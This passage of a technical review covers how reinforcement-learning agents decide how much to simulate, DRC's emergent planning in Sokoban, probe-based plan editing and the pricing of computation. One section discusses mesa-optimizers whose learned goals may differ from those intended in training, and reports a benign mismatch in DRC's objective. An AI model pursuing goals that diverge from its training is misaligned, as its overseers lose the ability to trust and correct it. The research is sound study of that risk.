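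$$\gamma\, v(s, \text{after thinking}) > v(s, \text{acting now}).$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.9, thinking must raise the expected return by more than 11%. In an example corridor of ten squares, the agent starts with two internal states, one that makes it walk away from the goal and one that makes it walk towards the goal. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch to the better internal state and then walk. After four rounds, it walks without switching first when it is close to the goal, and after ten it never switches.

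The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. It also concerns a policy that is optimal in every situation, which a network of limited size may never learn. Jensen and colleagues' maze agents, for example, never entirely stopped running rollouts.

### A network that benefits from waiting

The recurrent network that solved 99% of Sokoban levels without a world model is called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board in each of its three layers. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours, using the same weights for every square. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, making nine updates in a row, and carries the memory over to the next move.

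Guez and colleagues proposed judging whether such an agent plans by what it can do. They looked for three abilities:

- **Handling unfamiliar situations.** After training on levels with four boxes, DRC lost only 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven. I2A had lost 34.
- **Learning from few examples.** After training on 10,000 levels, its success rate on new levels was 6.5 points lower than on the training levels. A smaller version with one layer and one update per move lost 33.5 points.
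- **Using extra time.** When the researchers made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

Explicit search still did better on the hardest levels, but it took much longer. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in 10 hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

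Behaviour alone can't show whether the network plans. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by researchers at the non-profit FAR AI about a replica of DRC, asked whether the extra steps might simply let the network process the current picture further, as extra layers would. Researchers had to look inside the network to answer this.

### Reading the plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* defines an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This definition doesn't refer to an explicit world model.

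The study used *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for a single square in one layer. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of this information.

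Together, the predictions form a map of arrows across the board. During the first few steps of a level, the paths usually grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the arrows first showed a direct route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked.

Next, the researchers edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. This made the agent take the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar size did so in 28% to 34% of levels. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they were less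 varied than 200 separate designs would be.

Results on a further 200 levels bear on the commenter's question. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target blocks the way to another box. The agent solved none of these levels when it acted at once and most when it had time to think first. Editing its plan, for example by adding a step into the corridor, also let it solve levels without the extra time. Better processing of the picture could explain why waiting helps, but not why changing a few arrows in the plan has a similar effect.

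There is strong evidence that the network has a plan and that the plan guides its moves. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples of plans changing.

### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that their DRC agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step loses 0.1 points. They propose that the agent does this to gain time for more updates before it makes a push it can't undo. If so, the agent controls how much it computes without a separate manager.

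Several results fit this reading. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level. When a circle began, the agent's plan scored 51, compared with 68 at the same point in other levels, where 100 means a perfect match with the later box moves. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

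But an agent that wandered until it had a plan would produce much of the same evidence, circling when its plan was poor and stopping once the plan was ready, even if training had never taught it to delay. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could also choose to wait, with a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1 points per step. When waiting lost fewer points than moving, the networks waited more and circled less, while the total time spent waiting and circling stayed about the same. Training had evidently shaped how the networks delayed, which supports the idea that the delay is useful.

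The same experiment gives less support to the idea that the network balances the value of extra time against the penalty for waiting. The metacontroller pondered more when the penalty for pondering was low, but these networks did not delay more when the penalty for waiting was halved. Their success rates also ranged from 60% to 70%, so they differed in performance as well as in how they used the time.

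The agent also seems to wait too little, since forced waiting helps it solve more levels. *Pacing Outside the Box* suggests that haste may be reasonable given the penalty per step, and the training settings support this. Future rewards and penalties are discounted by 3% per step, so six idle steps add about 0.56 points in penalties and also delay every later reward. If those steps raise the chance of solving a level by 0.05 and the solution takes 30 moves, the gain is only about 0.28 points, counting the rewards for the last box and for finishing, and the penalties avoided by finishing early. Waiting on every level would then lower the return, but waiting only on levels where it helps a lot could raise it.

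### How the network builds a plan

The same group later traced the plan to particular weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the 96 numbers the network stores for each square across its three layers, 59 represent future movements. For example, a high value in one of these "path channels" means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%.

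The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Its weights extend each path by a square or so per update, usually straight ahead and sometimes round a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. Where paths for the same box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

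The weights in step 2 encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of what a world model predicts. So although DRC has no separate world model, it has learned parts of one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves more generally that a predictive model of the environment can be recovered from an agent's policy if the agent performs well enough.

### The case for a separate model

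*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) argues for world models but acknowledges that model-free methods are far more popular than model-based ones because they are simple and scale well. If planning can arise inside an ordinary network, a designer needs reasons besides planning itself to build a separate model and a manager to control it.

One reason for explicit planning is that people can inspect it. The designers of a model-based agent decide where its model is and how it learns, so there is "no mystery involved", as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) puts it. Thinker's rollouts are pictures that anyone can look at. Reading DRC's plan, by contrast, took several studies, and the probes worked only because the researchers guessed correctly what to look for. But a separate model is not automatically readable. MuZero's model predicts internal states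 that need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, performance stayed about the same, so making a model more readable may not reduce performance much.

A separate model can also serve several tasks, as I2A's did for five versions of MiniPacman. But in the MuZero results, even an exact simulator helped little when the prior and value estimates did not suit the new situation, and if they do suit it, the agent may not need the model.

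The argument most relevant to metacontrol is that a designer can count calls to a separate model, penalize each one and set a limit. DRC runs nine updates before every move, however easy the move is. It can run more only by making extra moves in the game, so the same penalty applies to computation and movement. A designer can't penalize them differently unless the game lets the agent wait.

### Search that nobody programmed

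DRC also matters to AI safety research. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The worry is that these goals could differ from those intended in training. Taufeeque and colleagues write that their 2025 analysis settles whether such agents exist, and they offer DRC as an example.

The researchers also found a small mismatch between what the network computes and what its training rewarded. The reward falls with every step, but the values in the path channels don't reflect the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths anyway, because that path is the first to connect the box to its target. The researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer one. They call the mismatch benign. The network still pushes boxes onto targets, as its designers wanted,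 so the study is not evidence that a network has acquired a harmful goal.

Whether DRC searches depends partly on the definition. Under the 2024 study's definition, an agent searches only if it generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. The study concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search this way, because the researchers found no value attached to each plan. The 2025 study found competing paths and a mechanism that selects the stronger one, but a path's strength is not an estimate of the reward a whole plan would bring.

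The network learned this procedure without being programmed to, but its design made the learning easier. Its memory is laid out like the board, and its updates pass information between neighbouring squares, which suits a puzzle about moving boxes across a grid. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also found signs of planning in MiniPacman and in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that model-free recurrent agents in a more natural setting show planning-like behaviour, such as returning to earlier places and exploring where they are uncertain. This behaviour is weaker evidence of planning than a plan that researchers can read and edit.

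## How the agents price computation and when adaptive control pays

The agents differ in what they can choose, the penalty they incur for a simulation, and which of their parts learns from that penalty. The table compares the main agents. A simulation's starting point is the real or imagined state it begins from.

| Agent | Chooses when to stop | Chooses the model | Chooses the starting point | Price of simulating | Part that pays | Compared with a fixed budget |
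|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacontroller, one expert | Yes | No | No | Constant τ per ponder step | Manager | Total loss 11% or 15% lower, depending on the expert |
| Metacontroller, two experts | Yes | Yes | No | A constant τ for each expert | Manager | Better in 9% of trained versions |
| Imagination-based planner | Yes | No | Yes | Constant τ, or zero at first and 0.5 more after each action | Manager | No comparison on the spaceship; in mazes, about 25% closer to the best reward than fixed search patterns |
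| I2A | No | No | No | None | None | Has a fixed budget itself |
| Thinker | No | No | Yes | None | None | Has a fixed budget itself |
| Dynamic Thinker | Yes | No | Yes | Constant τ per step, real or imaginary | Whole agent | Better in 18 of 23 cases |
| Maze agent | Yes | No | No | 120 ms of a 20-second episode | Whole network | 7.54 rewards, against 6.75 with as many rollouts at random times |
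| AVIC-R | Once, in advance | No | No | 0.1 per camera movement, and 0.5 for a wrong skip | Policy model | Same accuracy as two views every time (80%, with GPT-4.1) |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained | Before each rollout | No | No | 0.2 per imagined step | Horizon layer and action policy | More tasks solved than with any fixed horizon |

The last column mixes several measures, so it does not rank the agents.

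### Kinds of price

A constant penalty for each simulation suits an agent on a rented processor, where a second of computing costs the same whenever the agent uses it. The planner's rising penalty instead represents growing time pressure.

In the maze, the agent gives up the rewards it could have earned in the time a rollout takes. Jensen and colleagues' agent collects 7.54 rewards in 20 seconds, or one every 2.65 seconds, so it loses about 0.045 rewards on average for each 120-millisecond rollout, though the true figure varies over the episode. In the main version, every rollout takes the same time, whether it has two imagined moves or eight. Jensen and colleagues also trained a version in which rollouts with more imagined moves take more time.

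The penalty for computing can also depend on the order of the computations. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent chooses between snack foods by drawing noisy samples of their values. Each sample carries a penalty, and switching to a different item adds another. The agent therefore has to keep track of which item it sampled last, and Chen and colleagues could decode that item from the network's activity almost perfectly.

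AVIC-R counts a wrong answer as one and a half errors if the agent skipped simulation, and as one error if it simulated first. Because the extra penalty is for skipping wrongly and not for using computation, the policy that earns the most reward is no longer the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and computation.

I2A and Thinker have a fixed budget and no penalty for computation. One advantage is that the designer can change the budget after training. Chung and colleagues tested a Thinker agent trained with 19 imaginary steps per move on other numbers of steps. After training a manager at one value of τ, the designer can't adjust its computation this way unless τ is one of the manager's inputs.

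The agents also differ in which part learns from the penalty on computation. In the metacontroller and the planner, only the manager does. In Imagine-then-Plan, Liu and colleagues train the choice of horizon and the choice of action on the same penalized reward, so the agent can save computation by taking actions that leave less to imagine later. This is useful if it finds a simpler route to the goal, but the same incentive favours ending a task early when success is unlikely.

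### A constant price is an average budget

A designer may prefer to set a limit, such as "three simulations per episode on average", instead of a price. The two are closely related. Let $\bar L(\pi)$ be the average task loss of a policy $\pi$ and $\bar N(\pi)$ its average number of simulations. Suppose that $\pi^*$ minimizes $\bar L + \tau \bar N$ and that it uses $B$ simulations on average. Then for any policy $\pi$ that uses $B$ or fewer,

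$$\bar L(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar L(\pi^*) + \tau\,\big(B - \bar N(\pi)\big)\ \ge\ \bar L(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi^*$ has the lowest total, and the second because $\pi$ stays within the budget. So $\pi^*$ has the lowest task loss of all policies that use at most $B$ simulations on average. τ is the *Lagrange multiplier* for that limit, which is roughly how much the loss would fall if the average budget allowed one more simulation.

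On a graph of average loss against average number of simulations, each policy is a point, and policies with the same total lie on a straight line with slope −τ. The lowest such line that still touches a point gives the minimum total. As τ changes, the line tilts, and the points it touches trace the lower convex edge of the set.

Some budgets are hard to reach by adjusting τ. In the earlier case, the loss is 0.50 after zero or one simulation and 0.20 after two. The best choice is to simulate twice when τ is below 0.15 and not at all when it is above. No value of τ makes one simulation the best choice. An agent can still average one by tossing a coin between none and two, which gives an average loss of 0.35, but a designer who raises τ past 0.15 will see the average jump from two to zero.

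The planner's rising penalty on ponder steps corresponds to a weighted budget. With three burns, the penalty per step is 0 before the first burn, 0.5 before the second and 1.0 before the third. A step before the third burn therefore uses twice as much of the budget as a step before the second, and a step before the first uses none.

Because of this equivalence, a designer with a budget $B$ could adjust τ during training, raising it whenever average use exceeds $B$ and lowering it otherwise. Hamrick and colleagues instead trained a separate agent at each of 21 values of τ. Since $B$ limits only average use, a robot that has to react within two seconds also needs a cap on each decision. All the agents in the table that choose when to stop have some kind of cap.

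The graph can also be used to compare agents without deciding how heavily to penalize computation. Hamrick and colleagues plotted task loss against the average number of ponder steps. With the two good models, the metacontroller had lower loss than fixed budgets did at the same average number of steps. Liu and colleagues report similar figures on ALFWorld, the household benchmark, for their agent and two other methods that train with a world model. They measure computation as the number of extra tokens, as a share of what the agent would use if it always imagined five steps.

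| Trained agent | Tasks solved | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| D2PO | 76.3% | 0.29 |
| VAGEN | 78.9% | 0.18 |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 88.6% | 0.21 |

D2PO solves fewer tasks than Imagine-then-Plan and uses more computation, so it is worse no matter how much weight computation is given. VAGEN uses slightly less computation than Imagine-then-Plan, but its success rate is 9.7 points lower. It would be the better choice only if saving 0.01 of computation were worth more than 3.2 points of success, which seems unlikely in practice.

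### The units of the price

A designer sets τ in units of task loss, which rarely mean anything outside the task. In the spaceship task, each ring of the bullseye spans a loss of 0.03, so at τ = 0.03 a simulation is worth running if it brings the ship one ring closer to the centre. Neither the task nor the hardware determines this threshold, so an agent can be economical only relative to the designer's choice. If the designer multiplied all the losses by 100 and left τ at 0.03, the same agent would have almost no reason to limit its simulations.

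In principle, the price follows from two quantities in a common currency:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{cost of one simulation}}{\text{value of reducing the task loss by one unit}} .$$

τ should equal the cost of a simulation divided by the value of a unit of task loss. A two-second simulation on a processor that rents for $3.60 an hour costs $0.002, so τ should be 0.02 if a unit of task loss is worth $0.10, and 0.0002 if it is worth $10. Measurements of latency, energy or money supply only the numerator, because the value of a unit of task loss depends on how much someone cares about the task.

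Liu and colleagues measured how long imagining takes but did not use that time to set the penalty of 0.2 per imagined step, which was an ordinary training setting. The median decision took 14.2 seconds, including about 7.8 seconds of imagining, and one decision in a hundred took more than 44.7 seconds. If a typical decision includes about one imagined step and a success is worth 1, the penalty makes a success worth only 39 seconds of imagining. For a user willing to wait ten minutes for a success, the penalty should be about 0.013.

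The unit used to measure computation can also be wrong. AVIC-R, for example, penalizes each camera movement, but Yu and colleagues set the world model to produce eight target views, so a plan with one movement may take about as long to render as a plan with six.

When simulation takes time in the task itself, the designer only has to set the durations accurately. Jensen and colleagues' agent thought for about 50 milliseconds less than people did, and they list the assumed durations as one possible reason. Muppidi and colleagues' gate for real-time games comes closer to using measured durations, because it also worked when the search and the game ran on separate processors.

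### When adapting pays

Suppose half of all episodes are easy and half are hard. An easy episode has a loss of 0.10 without simulation and 0.02 after one or more simulations. A hard episode starts at 0.60, and each simulation lowers the loss by 0.10, down to 0.10 after five. If the charge per simulation is τ = 0.03, the best fixed budget is five simulations, which gives an average task loss of 0.06 plus 0.15 in charges, for a total of 0.21. An agent that simulates once on easy episodes and five times on hard ones has the same task loss but averages three simulations, so its charges fall to 0.09 and its total to 0.15.

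The advantage depends strongly on the price:

| τ | Best fixed budget | Total, fixed | Total, adaptive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or more | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 5 | 0.31 | 0.21 | **0.10** |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.09 | 0 or 1 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Unnecessary simulation does little harm when the penalty for simulating, τ, is near zero, and neither agent should simulate when the penalty is very high. Adapting the amount of simulation helps most at τ = 0.05, where a fixed budget means simulating too much on easy episodes or too little on hard ones. An experiment that tests only one value of τ can therefore make the same manager look valuable or useless, depending on the value chosen.

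Adaptive control gains nothing, however heavily computation is penalized, if all episodes are identical or differ only in difficulty. Adding 0.30 to every loss in the easy episodes would make them much harder, but one simulation would still be the right number. The right number depends on how much simulation reduces the loss, so a correlation between difficulty and effort, like the metacontroller's, is only indirect evidence of good control.

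Episodes count as identical only if their simulations also give the same results. In the earlier example of an untested throw, every episode starts the same way, but the robot saves half a simulation on average by stopping after a simulated miss, without choosing any worse.

In the easy-and-hard example, the manager can distinguish easy episodes from hard ones because one simulation is worth running in both, and its result shows which kind of episode it is. Suppose instead that the manager had to classify each episode from the scene alone. At τ = 0.03, treating an easy episode as hard would add 0.12 to the total, and treating a hard one as easy would add 0.28. If the manager made both mistakes equally often, an error rate of 30% would eliminate the whole gain.

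Running the manager also takes computation. The adaptive agent makes four choices per episode on average, three to simulate and one to stop. If each choice carries a penalty of 0.015, half the penalty for a simulation, the four choices cancel the gain of 0.06. With GPT-4.1, the prompted version of AVIC spent longer on its manager's decisions than on rendering.

### How training goes wrong

Even where adapting would help, training may not find the right policy. A common failure is that the manager stops simulating altogether. This risk came from the untrained controller in the metacontroller and from the reward in AVIC-R. Besides adding the wrong-skip penalty, Yu and colleagues avoided a large penalty for unreadable output. Such a penalty could have led the policy to default to "skip" with an empty plan, the easiest answer to write correctly.

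When they trained without the wrong-skip penalty, the share of calls that improved the answer fell from 38.2% before training to 19.5%. The remaining calls had become less useful as well. (This measure also depends on the plans and the rendered pictures, and it is hard to reconcile with some of their other figures.)

The remedies differ in how long they distort the objective. The metacontroller's entropy bonus and AVIC-R's wrong-skip penalty apply throughout training, so they also affect the final policy. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their agent for using the world model, but only in an early phase. Paglieri and colleagues left the computation penalty out of their main training. Liu and colleagues first used computed labels to teach their agent which horizons to choose, which took 13.3 of the agent's 35.6 GPU-hours of training.

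The opposite failure is too much simulation, often caused by the entropy bonus. The bonus favours randomness, so it made the metacontroller simulate too much at high prices and the planner simulate too little at low ones. In the metacontroller with two experts, raising the price of the ordinary network did not always reduce its share of the ponder steps. Hamrick and colleagues note that in these cases the best policy was to use only the ordinary network, but the bonus kept the manager using both experts.

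When the parts train together, the best policy for the manager changes as the other parts improve. Suppose τ = 0.03 and each simulation in a hard episode at first lowers the loss by only 0.02. The manager should not simulate then, but it should simulate five times once each simulation lowers the loss by 0.10. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing every part except the manager. Liu and colleagues froze the world model but kept training the choice of actions.

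Making the manager learn more slowly may help when everything has to train together. Pascanu and colleagues gave their planner's manager a third of the controller's learning rate and a tenth of the world model's. Hamrick and colleagues searched for the best rates, and the manager's was lower than the interaction network's in 17 of the 21 metacontrollers that used only that network. A lower rate gives the other parts time to improve before the manager's policy settles, but REINFORCE's gradients are noisy and need small steps anyway, so the rates alone don't show which reason matters more. Another option is to start training with τ at zero and raise it once the controller can use what it simulates.
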